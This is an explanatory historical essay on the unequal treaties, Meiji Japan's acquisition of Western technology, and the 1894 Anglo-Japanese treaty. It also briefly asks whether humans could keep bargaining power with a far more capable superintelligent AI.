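# How weaker states caught up with the treaty powers, and whether humans could do the same with superintelligent AI

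## The unequal treaties and how they ended

The unequal treaties were agreements that Western states pressed on governments in Asia, Africa and the Pacific, mostly during the nineteenth century. They left the weaker state independent in name, but it typically could no longer try foreigners in its own courts or set its own import duties. China signed the best known, the Treaty of Nanjing, in 1842 after losing a war to Britain. Under the treaty, China opened five ports and gave up Hong Kong Island. Siam (now Thailand) signed with Britain in 1855, and Japan with five Western states in 1858. Japan then forced similar terms on Korea in 1876. Historians call the states that held these special rights, nearly all of them Western, the treaty powers.

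None of these arrangements survives. Japan ended the foreign courts in 1899 and the fixed tariff in 1911, about fifty years after it signed the treaties. China needed a century to do the same, and colonial powers took over most of the other states before they could.

### What Japan signed in 1858

Townsend Harris, the American consul, signed the first of Japan's full commercial treaties at Edo (now Tokyo) on 29 July 1858. British forces were then fighting in China, and Harris used the news to press the Japanese for concessions, according to *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999). Lord Elgin arrived from China a few weeks later with little time to spare, based his treaty on the American text and signed it for Britain on 26 August.

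Under the British *Treaty of Peace, Friendship, and Commerce*, the British consul tried Britons accused of crimes against Japanese people, applying British law. British authorities also handled disputes between Britons. Japanese people accused of crimes against Britons remained under Japanese law. The treaty gave Britain extraterritoriality, the right of a foreign state to try its own citizens in its own courts on another state's soil. According to Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism*, Western states ran forty-four such courts in Japan's ports by the mid-1880s. One notorious case began in 1886, when the British freighter *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. The officers and crew took the two lifeboats, every Japanese passenger drowned, and the British court at Hyogo acquitted the crew of misconduct.

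The powers had an argument for these courts, since Japanese officials commonly tortured suspects and the country had no properly published criminal or civil code. Cortazzi adds that if Japan had mistreated foreign merchants, public anger in Britain would have led to reprisals that damaged Japanese sovereignty more than the consular courts did. Whether or not these arguments justified the courts, Japan could fix the legal faults the powers objected to.

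An appendix set the duties. Gold, silver and personal belongings entered free. Coal, ships' supplies, steam machinery and some other goods were taxed at 5 per cent, alcohol at 35 per cent, and all other imports at 20 per cent. Exports were taxed at 5 per cent. Elgin secured the 5 per cent import rate for cotton and woollen cloth, which British manufacturers were keen to sell. These rates were not especially low, but Japan had lost tariff autonomy, the right to set its own import duties without another state's consent. In 1866 the Western envoys, led by the British minister Harry Parkes, obtained a uniform import duty of 5 per cent, which cost the shogun's government revenue it badly needed.

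The treaties also opened ports where foreigners could live and lease land, beginning with Kanagawa, Nagasaki and Hakodate in 1859. Niigata and Hyogo (Kobe) were to follow. From most of these ports, foreigners could travel only about ten *ri* (39 kilometres) inland. This limit later gave Japan something to bargain with, because foreign traders wanted access to the interior.

Elgin also inserted a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled Britain to any privilege Japan gave another country but gave Japan no such right in return. In *The Most-Favored-Nation Treatment in Japan’s Treaty Practice during the Period 1854–1905*, Murase (1976) describes such one-sided clauses as a way of securing "equality in exploitation" among competing powers. Austria-Hungary had almost no trade with Japan when it signed a treaty in 1869, but Parkes supplied the draft and used it to widen foreigners' exemption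 from Japanese law. Britain then gained the wider exemption through its own clause.

The most-favoured-nation clause made it hard for Japan to undo the system one partner at a time. The United States agreed to a new tariff treaty in 1878, on condition that the other powers sign similar ones. They did not, so the treaty never took effect. In 1888 Japan granted Mexican citizens the right to live and trade anywhere in the country. Japan held that foreigners who wanted access to the interior had to accept the jurisdiction of Japanese courts. Britain replied in 1889 that its own clause entitled British subjects to the same privileges as Mexicans. Cortazzi and colleagues note of an earlier American case that the powers would claim such rights without accepting Japanese jurisdiction.

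Both treaties also let either side request a revision from July 1872, on a year's notice, but did not oblige the other side to agree. Harris's *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, which "The World and Japan" Database prints in full, let Japan buy the kinds of ships and guns that had helped pressure it into signing. Japan could buy warships, steamers and cannon in the United States and hire American scientists, artisans and military men.

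### Courts and tariffs came back separately

Treaty revision means replacing these terms, above all ending extraterritoriality and restoring tariff autonomy. In Japan, an 1894 treaty with Britain ended the consular courts from 1899, and tariff autonomy followed twelve years later, in 1911. China recovered tariff autonomy first. The United States accepted the principle of Chinese tariff autonomy in July 1928, in the agreement printed as the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 773*, but gave up its courts only with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Republic of China* (1943). In Turkey, the foreign courts ended in 1923, but the *Commercial Convention*, in the Turkish Embassy's text, still tied import duties to a 1916 tariff.

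Hotta-Lister, in the volume by Cortazzi and colleagues, explains that the Japanese public felt the foreign courts as a humiliation but took little interest in tariffs, which did not affect them directly. Japan could also answer the legal objection with legal reform, and by 1890 it was arguing that a country with Western-style codes and a parliament owed foreigners no special judges. Legal reform could not settle the tariff dispute, which was about money. Japan wanted revenue after its costly war with Russia in 1904–05, and British textile and machinery makers expected to lose sales.

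Britain and China agreed to end the remaining British privileges in January 1943, but that date can mislead. Bickers (2013), in *Signing off on the 'unequal treaties'*, calls the agreement "partly academic" at the time. Britain had already surrendered some of its possessions since 1927, and Japan had occupied many of the others during the war, including the international settlement at Shanghai.

### Sixteen places with British courts

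Britain ran the largest system of extraterritorial courts. Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where it operated them and how each set ended.

| Place | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1825 | 1830 | Occupation by France |
| Tunisia | 1825 | 1881 | Occupation by France |
| Zanzibar | 1886 | 1890 | British protectorate |
| Tonga | 1879 | 1890 | British protectorate |
| Madagascar | 1865 | 1896 | Occupation by France |
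| Samoa | 1879 | 1899 | Occupation by Germany and the United States |
| Japan | 1856 | 1899 | Negotiation |
| Congo | 1884 | 1908 | Occupation by Belgium |
| Korea | 1883 | 1910 | Occupation by Japan |
| Morocco | 1825 | 1912 | French protectorate |
| Tripoli | 1825 | 1912 | Italian protectorate |
| Egypt | 1825 | 1914 | British protectorate |
| Turkey | 1825 | 1923 | Negotiation |
| Iran | 1825 | 1928 | Negotiation |
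| Thailand | 1855 | 1937 | Negotiation |
| China | 1833 | 1943 | Negotiation |

British courts ended by negotiation in five places and by occupation or protectorate in eleven (a protectorate keeps its local ruler but hands control to an outside power). In those eleven, a colonial power set up its own jurisdiction and the other states with courts there gave up their claims, so the local state did not recover jurisdiction. Japan appears in the table both as a state that freed itself from the British courts and as the occupier of Korea.

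Twelve of the sixteen endings came by 1914, and of those only Japan's was negotiated. All four endings after the First World War were negotiated. So a good part of success may have been remaining an independent state until then, which is different from catching up.

Studying only the five negotiated endings can make reform look more effective than it was, which statisticians call a selection effect. Suppose a researcher finds that all five governments rewrote their laws and hired foreign advisers, so that reform seems to have worked every time. If the other eleven governments had done the same things, reform would have worked in only five cases out of sixteen, or 31 per cent, and the researcher could not know this from the successes alone. That figure gives a sense of how many failures a history of Japan leaves out, but it does not estimate any real state's chances, because the table covers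 only British courts and counts Tonga and China as one case each.

### Four conditions and the evidence for them

Explanations of why some weaker states caught up with the treaty powers usually cite four conditions: the powers' lead was limited and its sources could be copied, the weaker state had an effective government, the powers were rivals, and the weaker state proved its strength in battle.

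A lead is finite and imitable if a follower can buy, study and copy what the leader has before the leader gets too far ahead to catch. A state that bought foreign machines and then made its own would be evidence of such a lead, while a state that copied diligently and still fell further behind would be evidence against it.

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, legislate and raise forces across its whole territory. Japan lacked it in 1862, when samurai from the domain of Satsuma killed a British merchant on the road near Yokohama. Britain demanded punishment and compensation, but the shogun's government could not make Satsuma comply, and the next year a British fleet destroyed half the town of Kagoshima. If capacity mattered, states that built it should have had their treaties revised sooner, and states that were colonised should mostly have lacked it. A well-run state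 that was colonised anyway would count against the theory, as would a weak state that regained legal jurisdiction over foreigners.

It is harder to judge whether rivalry among the strong powers helped weaker states. In theory, a power looking for trade or an ally might offer better terms than the others. Kayaoglu finds little evidence of this. The powers consulted each other over Japan's demands and stayed united at conferences in Tokyo in 1882, Washington in 1921 and Lausanne in 1923. Hoare, writing in the volume by Cortazzi and colleagues, sees less unity. In 1873 Italy was ready to give up some legal protection for access to inland silk markets, until the other powers put pressure on it, and over the following years they grew steadily less united. The best example of rivalry helping may be the later American surrender of rights in China, which Ma, in *The Relinquishment of Unequal Treaties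 in 1943*, connects to a wartime propaganda contest with Japan. Rivalry could also help by frightening the weaker state into learning faster. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion.

Battlefield proof is the claim that the treaty powers made concessions only to states that had shown they could win a war. It can be tested against the order of events. Concessions that came soon after a victory are consistent with the claim but do not prove it. It is evidence against the claim if concessions were signed before any victory, if they were granted to a state that never won a war, or if a victory brought no concessions.

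These conditions may not explain everything. Western merchants complained of unjust local courts in both Asia and Latin America, but Kayaoglu points out that Western states never imposed extraterritoriality in Latin America. Belgium, Greece and Switzerland were not great powers, yet they held extraterritorial rights in the Ottoman Empire or China. After a bomb meant for the sultan killed twenty-six people in 1905, an Ottoman court sentenced a Belgian, Charles Joris, to death, but Belgium claimed jurisdiction and the Ottomans released him. Belgium's military strength can hardly explain his release. Kayaoglu argues that Western jurists divided the world into civilised states and the rest, so a state had to be reclassified as civilised as well as grow stronger.

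### How long catching up takes

The gap between leader and follower has a simple arithmetic. Suppose one number measures each side's capability, and each number grows at a steady rate. The follower draws level after

time = ln(leader/follower) / (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kant (2018), in *Income Convergence and the Catch-up Index*, derives a version with yearly compounding for incomes of poor and rich countries. Take a leader four times as capable as the follower, growing at 2 per cent a year while the follower grows at 5. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.03 gives 46 years. Double the head start to eight times and the wait rises to 69 years. Let the leader grow at 4 per cent instead, with the original head start, and it rises to 139. At 5 per cent the follower never arrives. The difference in growth rates usually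 matters more than the size of the head start.

Japan ended the unequal treaties long before its income matched Britain's. Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025), in *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*, put Japanese income per head at 29.9 per cent of the British level in 1874, 29.1 per cent in 1890 and 32.5 per cent in 1909. If that ratio had kept growing at its 1890–1909 rate, Japan would have needed about another 190 years to reach parity. But British courts in Japan closed in 1899, and Japan regained tariff autonomy in 1911.

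The treaty powers were evidently not judging states by income per head. A poor country can put its money and its best people into a navy, a legal code and a few industries, and modernise its farms later. Japan's growth was uneven in this way. Between 1891 and 1920, output per worker in Japanese mining and manufacturing grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than in Britain, but in commerce and services it grew only about a third of a point faster. Income per head averages over these differences. It also doesn't show whether a state has become strong enough to deter coercion, which may be all it needs. And growth rates change. Japan reached 90 per cent of British income per head by 1970 and had passed Britain by 1990, much sooner than the 1909 figures implied.

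### Why people now ask this about AI

Allan Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that technology creates options and that military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. His example was Japan, whose rulers, in his telling, had turned away from firearms and kept the outside world at a distance for some two centuries. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and a demonstration of cannon fire. Within fifteen years, a revolution known as the Meiji Restoration returned authority to the emperor and began a rush to modernise. Japan had been able to live differently only while stronger states allowed it. The podcast's summary, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, describes a similar pressure today on companies and countries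 that fear AI but build it anyway, in case less careful rivals get there first.

Dafoe's comparison concerns competition between groups of humans. It is more worrying if humanity as a whole is in Japan's position and the stronger party is superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking that matters. The main worry is then the leader's growth rate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people may soon build a system able to develop its own successor, which could set off repeated self-improvement. In another issue, he presented a computer-checked AI proof as an early example of science advancing faster than humans can understand it. If AI keeps improving faster than humans do, the formula gives no date for catching up, however small the initial gap. But Japan changed its terms with Britain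 when its income per head was about a third of Britain's, so humans might not need parity to bargain. They would still need something that the stronger side wanted or could not easily take.

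## How Japan acquired Western technology

Japan's experience is a test of the first condition, that the lead was finite and could be imitated. Between the 1850s and the First World War, Japanese governments hired foreign experts, sent students abroad, built model factories, paid for translations, and bought warships that Japan could not yet build. Some of these efforts worked much better than others, and economic historians disagree about which mattered most.

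### Hired foreigners and students abroad

A purchasing agent for the shogun's government advised that Japan should bring back a foreign instructor, "a live machine", with each machine it bought. The government went on to hire about 2,400 such instructors, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). They worked a total of 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. Native English speakers supplied 59 per cent of that time, people from France and Belgium 17 per cent and Germans 13 per cent. More than half of the time went into teaching or into the ministries that oversaw railways, telegraphs, water supply and other public works. The Nippon.com history *Japan's Industrial Revolution* puts the total at about 3,000 foreign specialists, with more than 500 in the country in the peak year, 1876.

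The Japanese government's foreign staff were expensive. Thomas Kinder, a British engineer at the imperial mint, earned 1,045 yen a month, while the grand minister of state, Sanetomi Sanjo, earned 800. Foreign staff cost about 2 per cent of all government spending in 1876, and in 1879 their cost was equal to two-thirds of the public works budget.

That gave the government a good reason to train replacements. It founded the Imperial College of Engineering in 1871 and put Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, in charge. The college taught in English, using manuals by Dyer's teacher in Glasgow, and sent students to work for long periods in mines and companies. By the late 1880s some of its graduates were chief engineers of cotton mills.

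Sending students abroad cost much less than hiring foreign staff. Around a hundred officials and students left in 1871 on the Iwakura Mission, a two-year tour of the United States and Europe, and the government paid for many others to study overseas. In the 1870s these trips never took more than 0.2 per cent of the government's yearly spending, about a tenth of what it spent on foreign staff in 1876.

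### Model factories

The government opened a silk mill at Tomioka in 1872 with 300 of the latest French reeling machines. Paul Brunat led a team of French technicians, most of them women, who ran the mill and trained Japanese workers. Those workers taught the methods at other mills across the country, so Tomioka was useful for training whether or not it made money.

The government's attempt to mechanise cotton spinning went badly. From 1878 it set up model spinning mills, and it also bought British machines and resold them to private owners at subsidised prices. Japan still produced very little machine-spun yarn until 1885, and the government gave up on the policy in 1886.

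### Dictionaries and translated books

Books can spread codified knowledge, meaning know-how written down so that readers can use it without meeting its inventor. But at first translators could not turn Western technical books into usable Japanese, because the language had no words for railways, steam engines or telegraphs. Spelling out the foreign words phonetically would not have explained what they meant. If each translator had coined different terms, a reader who had learned the terms in one book could not have followed the next.

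Soon after Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853, the shogun's government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to translate Western texts. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese people already knew. Yukichi Fukuzawa, for example, joined the characters for "electric" and "message" in 1866 to make *denshin*, the word for telegraph.

The institute published a pocket English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. It printed only 200 copies at first, then many more in 1866. A dictionary with two to three times as many words, including many technical terms, came out in 1871. Before the 1860s, about 100 new words entered written Japanese each year. The rate rose to around 500 a year after the pocket dictionary and to more than 1,000 after the larger one.

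Japanese translators translated only 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 the total was 608. Juhász and colleagues looked up the biographies of everyone they could identify who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, and found that 74 per cent were government employees. The true share was probably higher, because biographical dictionaries leave out some of the jobs people held. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations when a competitor could paraphrase and sell them.

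Japan also needed people who could read the books. It made elementary school compulsory in 1872. Many parents resisted, but by 1890 about 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls were enrolled. The curriculum reserved at least 40 per cent of class time for scientific subjects. A new land tax helped pay for all this.

### Warships and guns

Some regional lords started copying Western weapons before the Meiji government existed. The Saga domain made guns modelled on the latest British Armstrongs. The Satsuma domain built a furnace for casting iron cannon and a small shipyard. The British fleet destroyed both when it bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, though Satsuma's home-made cannon did serious damage to the British ships. Two years later Satsuma sent a mission to England, partly to ask the machine maker Platt Brothers for help with a cotton mill.

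Buying a modern navy was quicker than building one. In 1905, the year Japan defeated Russia, most Japanese warships were still British-made (Gilli and Gilli 2019, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*). The navy bought particular foreign models, tested them thoroughly and then worked on improved versions. By 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. By the 1920s Japanese dockyards could build warships as good as any in the world.

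Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, long before Japan could build its own modern warships. So Japan did not have to build such ships to get its treaties revised, but it did have to pay for, crew and maintain them. It also had to find willing sellers, and a navy that depends on foreign yards is in trouble if the seller refuses or sides with an enemy.

### Whether the books made a difference

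Juhász and colleagues argue that translation explains much of Japan's industrial growth. They first ask why that growth came so late. Japan had opened to Western trade by 1859 and carried out many of its main reforms by 1875, but manufactured goods stayed at about a quarter of its exports until 1883. Over the next thirteen years, the share rose to around 60 per cent. No other country or colony in their data had such a large increase between 1880 and 1910.

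They then counted the technical books available in 33 languages, using the catalogues of national libraries and a joint catalogue of more than 15,000 libraries. They included books on applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture, but not theoretical science or medicine. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who could read only Arabic had 71 to choose from.

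The number of technical books in Japanese grew quickly in the 1880s. Japan's national library holds 706 from 1880 or earlier, and 2,823 from 1890 or earlier. The 1890 figure is higher than the 1870 figure for any European language except English and French. These counts are rough, since a detailed spinning manual counts the same as a thin guide to bookkeeping, but a fourfold increase in ten years is too large to be a result of how the books were catalogued.

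The next step was to work out which industries had the most to learn from Britain. The authors took 460 English-language technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their wording with summaries of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. A program turned each set of texts into a list of numbers, one for every word or two-word phrase. A number is high if the term is common in that set and rare elsewhere. The score for an industry is then

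score = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

where P is the list for the patents and M is the list for that industry's manuals. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose the only terms were "spindle", "engine" and "hearth". If the patents had the numbers (3, 4, 0) and the yarn manuals (4, 3, 0), yarn would score 24 divided by 25, or 0.96. Charcoal manuals with the numbers (0, 3, 4) would score 12 divided by 25, or 0.48. Real scores are much lower because the vocabulary is so large. Textile goods scored highest, at up to about 0.15, while lead, spices and charcoal scored 0.01 or less.

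In Japan, industries with higher scores grew faster. Over roughly 25 years from the early 1880s, an industry with a score one standard deviation higher increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster. Its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster, which adds up to about 35 per cent over the period. The productivity estimate is less direct because it is inferred from trade flows. The score also accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries, so other causes could explain much of the rest.

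The authors think the books caused the growth, partly because they didn't find the same pattern in other poor countries. Outside Japan, the industries closest to British patents tended to grow more slowly than others. The link between closeness to patents and growth was more positive in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, but the study's coefficients for those regions add up to an effect of only about 0.8 percentage points a year, compared with 12 in Japan. The authors' explanation for the difference is that Japan started late and so had more to learn.

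The timing within Japan is more convincing. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in the high-scoring industries, as they did elsewhere in Asia. From 1875 to 1890, there was no clear relationship between an industry's score and its export growth. The relationship was strongly positive only when the period extended to 1895. A long-standing Japanese advantage, such as high literacy, would not explain this reversal.

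The score also does not depend on which books Japan chose to translate, so it cannot simply reflect officials backing industries that were about to succeed anyway. Results were similar with later British patents and with American ones. Leaving out textiles or allowing for each industry's use of steam power did not change the finding.

In the 1880s, graduates of the engineering college were also gaining experience, and from 1886 investors founded companies in unusual numbers. The graduates had studied in English, so they could read British manuals without a translation. Japanese-language books and these engineers appeared within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

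The study also leaves out much of what made the treaty powers dangerous, because it measures exports and so does not count guns or ships that Japan made for its own forces. Patents also leave out trade secrets and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down, such as the hand movements of an expert spinner.

The authors describe books as probably necessary but not sufficient. China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its growth did not pick up until after 1976, a delay the authors blame on Mao's policies.

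### Cotton spinning and the engineers

Masatatsu Ishikawa, an adviser to the lord of Satsuma, could read Dutch but not English. When the lord showed him an English book about cotton spinning, he had to send it to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. Juhász and colleagues use the story to show how much a language barrier could slow Japan down. *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth* (Braguinsky, 2015) follows Ishikawa's later career, which suggests that a translated book was not enough.

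The Meiji government made Ishikawa its main technical adviser on cotton, although he had no engineering training. Seventeen state-owned or subsidised mills opened between 1882 and 1885, and he or his associates set up ten of them. Braguinsky used monthly records from 1883 to 1886 to compare the mills Ishikawa guided with government-backed mills that got their advice from others. Ishikawa's mills produced about 25 per cent less yarn per spindle in use and 10 per cent less per worker.

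Some of his mistakes are easy to identify. He preferred water power, which limited where mills could be built and ran short in some seasons. He also recommended British machines with rollers designed for American cotton, which has longer fibres than the Japanese cotton the mills used.

Eiichi Shibusawa, who had founded Japan's first modern bank, took a different approach. He recruited Takeo Yamanobe, a 26-year-old who had gone to England to study the economics of insurance. Yamanobe switched to engineering and then worked ordinary shifts at a mill in Blackburn, Lancashire. After less than a year there, he knew he still needed help, so he had Platt Brothers adapt its machines to Japanese cotton and brought over William Nield, one of the firm's veteran engineers, to guide the installation.

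Shibusawa's Osaka Spinning Company began operating in 1883. It ran on steam, and he had planned for at least 10,000 spindles when a typical government-backed mill had 2,000. By 1886 it had over 30,000 spindles and was spinning more than 46 per cent of the industry's yarn.

Around 1887, three other engineers, all graduates of the Imperial College, happened to be in England ordering machines for different employers. Together they decided to import ring spinning frames instead of older machines called mules, and almost every new Japanese mill did the same. The industry association, which Yamanobe chaired from 1888, organised a mission to India to look for better cotton and sent members samples of yarn spun from it. Japan's yarn output passed its imports in 1890.

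Indian and American cotton was harder to adopt than the new machines, because each mill had to work out its own mixture of fibres. In 1893, mills with college-educated engineers used more than twice the share of Indian and American cotton that other mills did, and they were more productive and profitable. By 1898 the difference in productivity had disappeared as methods spread, but the mills with these engineers were still over two and a half times as large as the others.

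Engineers were scarce and well-financed companies could hire them more easily, so part of the engineers' apparent effect may be due to money. Braguinsky gives most of the credit to private enterprise and competition. The poor record of the government's mills supports him, but most of the engineers he names had studied at a government college. Several large companies also ran training schools for their workers, with textbooks translated mainly from Platt Brothers' catalogues and instructions.

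### Japanese and Chinese mills in 1910

By 1910 Japanese cotton mills got almost as much output from their equipment as British mills did. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared cotton mills around the world in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). The table combines his figures for wages and building costs with his estimates of output per unit of capital, as Juhász and colleagues report them.

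| Cotton mills around 1910 | Britain | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of capital, spinning (Britain = 100) | 100 | 96 | 79 |
| Output per unit of capital, weaving (Britain = 100) | 100 | 98 | 66 |
| Average weekly wage | $5.00 | $0.80 | $0.54 |
| Cost of a complete mill, per spindle | $12.72 | $24.57 | $16.32 |

Japan was much further behind in output per worker. One New England operative did as much work as 1.5 British operatives or nearly six Japanese or Chinese ones, so a British operative did the work of about four Japanese. But Japanese wages were so low that, on these figures, the labour for a given amount of cloth cost about a third less in Japan than in Britain. Japanese mills also ran for more than twice as many hours a year as English ones, which helped to cover the high cost of building them.

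Clark argues that poor countries had little difficulty importing machines or managers, and that local culture probably explains why their workers got less done. His case for culture rests mainly on ruling out other explanations, including training and management. But Braguinsky's evidence from the 1880s and 1890s suggests technical leadership did matter, at least in an industry's early years.

China and Japan could both buy British spinning machines, and a mill cost less in China, but the Chinese industry got less out of them. Since anyone could buy the machines, Japan's advantage lay in learning to use them. Japan was also copying a mature industry. Britain's first modern spinning mill had opened in 1771, and British patents from before 1853 explain more of Japan's export growth than later ones do.

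### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

Naval technology changed faster than cotton spinning, but before 1914 a follower could still catch up quickly. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every existing one obsolete. Germany had been building warships on any scale for only a little over ten years, and its naval chief had held back research on turbines. Gilli and Gilli calculate that Germany still copied the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

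Gilli and Gilli argue that copying of this kind has since become much harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The software on American fighters grew from 1,000 lines of code in 1958 to 5.6 million in 2015. Small errors can ruin such a machine. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made one stealth aircraft visible to radar.

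A country therefore needs very advanced laboratories and factories before it can use a stolen design, and ordinary civilian industry is no longer a good substitute. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit and spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew. Even the country that invented a technology can lose the knowledge needed to make it. The United States made a material for nuclear warheads in the 1980s, but when it later needed more, it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and over $90 million.

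Their main test is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers obtained about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth aircraft. China also acquired a stealth plane that had crashed in Serbia, and spent about $22 billion developing engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began, with weaker engines than its designers had intended and a shape that was easier to detect. Japan had worked with American arms makers for decades when it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16 in the 1980s and 1990s, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much.

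People trying to learn from superintelligent AI could face the same problem. If the AI could explain its methods in terms they could follow, they would be roughly where a Japanese mill owner was with a translated manual. Otherwise, having a copy of the system might help them as little as the stolen designs helped China.

Two cases are weak evidence for a change across a whole century, though, and the two countries had different starting points. Germany in 1906 already had world-class steel and chemical industries, while China in the 1990s had experience building only Soviet fighter designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The F-22 took the United States about twenty years to develop. If China needed as long to copy it, copying saved very little time, as Gilli and Gilli say, but a follower that takes as long as the leader did can still acquire the technology eventually.

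Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the argument in *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal that had published it. Horowitz had earlier warned that armed forces might be able to reverse engineer each other's systems quickly as military and commercial technology overlapped more. An article on the website China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities than the United States, though it accepts that attempts to leapfrog rivals can fail.

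China has kept developing fighters since then. *Decoding China's Sixth-Generation Fighter Aircraft Programme* (Khosla, 2024) reports that China showed a full-scale model of a new generation of fighter in November 2024, and it also reports a first flight over Chengdu. A first flight provides little evidence about engines or software, where Gilli and Gilli found the worst problems, but it does make it harder to believe that China is stuck.

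A weaker state may not need to copy the best weapon. Gilli and Gilli accept that cheaper systems such as missiles can offset some of an opponent's advantage, even if they cannot do everything a fighter or an aircraft carrier does. A weaker state can also buy what it cannot make, if someone will sell it. In 2016, after years of trying to copy Russian fighters, China bought twenty-four new ones from Russia.

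## The Anglo-Japanese treaty of 1894

On 16 July 1894, Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan when Lord Kimberley, the foreign secretary, and the Japanese diplomat Shuzo Aoki signed a new commercial treaty in London. Fighting between Japan and China broke out nine days later, on 25 July, the day the Japanese navy sank the *Kowshing*, a British-owned ship taking Chinese troops to Korea. So Japan's victory over China cannot have been Britain's reason for signing.

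Readers at the time could easily think, wrongly, that the treaty came after Japan's victories over China, because Japan did not officially publish it until 27 August, a month after its army had beaten Chinese troops at Asan in Korea. In *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, a Utah newspaper described the revision as following the announcement of Japan's victories. The belief has lasted, and a Japan Society book review describes the version most Japanese people remember from school, in which their country recovered its sovereignty by defeating China and Russia.

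British officials were not counting on a Japanese victory either. *Relationship with Distance* (Suzuki, 2015), a history of British and Japanese policy towards Korea, found that the admiral commanding British ships in East Asia expected China to win, partly because Japan had no ironclad battleship. Many Western observers in the region agreed with him. Naval intelligence officers in London thought Japan had the better fleet, but their report reached the Foreign Office only on 16 July, the day the treaty was signed.

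Under the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*, which "The World and Japan" Database prints in full, the British courts in Japan would close and Japanese courts would take over their cases. The foreign settlements at the ports would become part of the surrounding Japanese towns. In return, Britons could travel, live, trade and lease land anywhere in Japan. The most-favoured-nation clause now bound both countries. None of this could take effect for at least five years. The treaty had a fixed term, which later helped Japan recover its tariff autonomy.

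### The state that Britain was dealing with

In 1862 the shogun's government could not make the domain of Satsuma answer for the killing of a British merchant. The Meiji government solved this problem in 1871 by replacing the domains with prefectures run by its own governors. It also took over the domains' debts to foreigners. Hoare (1970), in *The Japanese Treaty Ports 1868-1899*, found that these claims ranged from a few hundred dollars of unpaid salary to thousands of dollars for cancelled contracts. Britain and Japan asked the French minister to arbitrate the hardest cases, and eventually settled all of them. With the domains gone, an agreement that the treaty powers made in Tokyo would probably hold in the rest of the country.

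In 1873 the government replaced the old rice taxes with a cash tax of 3 per cent of the value of land. The treaties held import duties at 5 per cent, so the government could not raise much from trade, and the land tax had to pay for most of the reforms that followed. The tax did not resolve any Western objection directly, but the courts, police and army depended on its revenue.

The government also introduced conscription in 1873. Four years later its conscripts defeated a rebellion by samurai from Satsuma. By 1894 the army had about 70,000 well-armed troops, a number the British mentioned when they discussed whether to negotiate.

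Legal reform addressed the powers' stated reason for having their own courts. Japan began issuing new criminal codes in 1873 and officially abolished torture in 1879. It was also gaining experience in judging foreigners. In 1872 British and American diplomats pressed the Japanese authorities to investigate the *Maria Luz*, a Peruvian ship in Yokohama harbour, after Chinese labourers escaped from it and said the crew was holding them against their will. A Japanese court freed the labourers, and Japan then claimed jurisdiction over all foreigners whose countries had no treaty with it. Peru objected, but the Russian tsar, as arbitrator, ruled for Japan in 1875.

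Commercial law took longer. In 1878 the trading company Jardine Matheson sued a Japanese businessman, Shojiro Goto, and the case dragged on into 1879 because Japanese courts had no recognised way of dealing with bankrupts. A bankrupt paid his creditors 6 per cent interest while he could get 12 to 18 per cent on the open market, so he made money by refusing to settle. The government issued the last of its legal codes only in 1898, four years after Britain signed the treaty.

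Japan adopted a constitution in 1889 and opened a parliament, the Diet, in 1890. These changes made Japan look more like a Western state, which strengthened its argument that foreigners no longer needed special judges. Opponents of the government could also attack the treaties in the Diet's elected lower house, and British diplomats watched the Diet closely.

### Hunting, cholera and a newspaper

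Kaoru Iokibe, a historian at the University of Tokyo, thinks earlier research concentrated too much on the consular courts. Iokibe (2015) argues in *How Meiji Japan Governed Foreigners* that Japan's real aim was to regain the power to make administrative regulations for foreigners. Any government needs these for everyday matters such as quarantine and harbours. But only a British court could punish a Briton, and Harry Parkes, the British minister until 1883, maintained that Japan could not make laws for Britons without British agreement.

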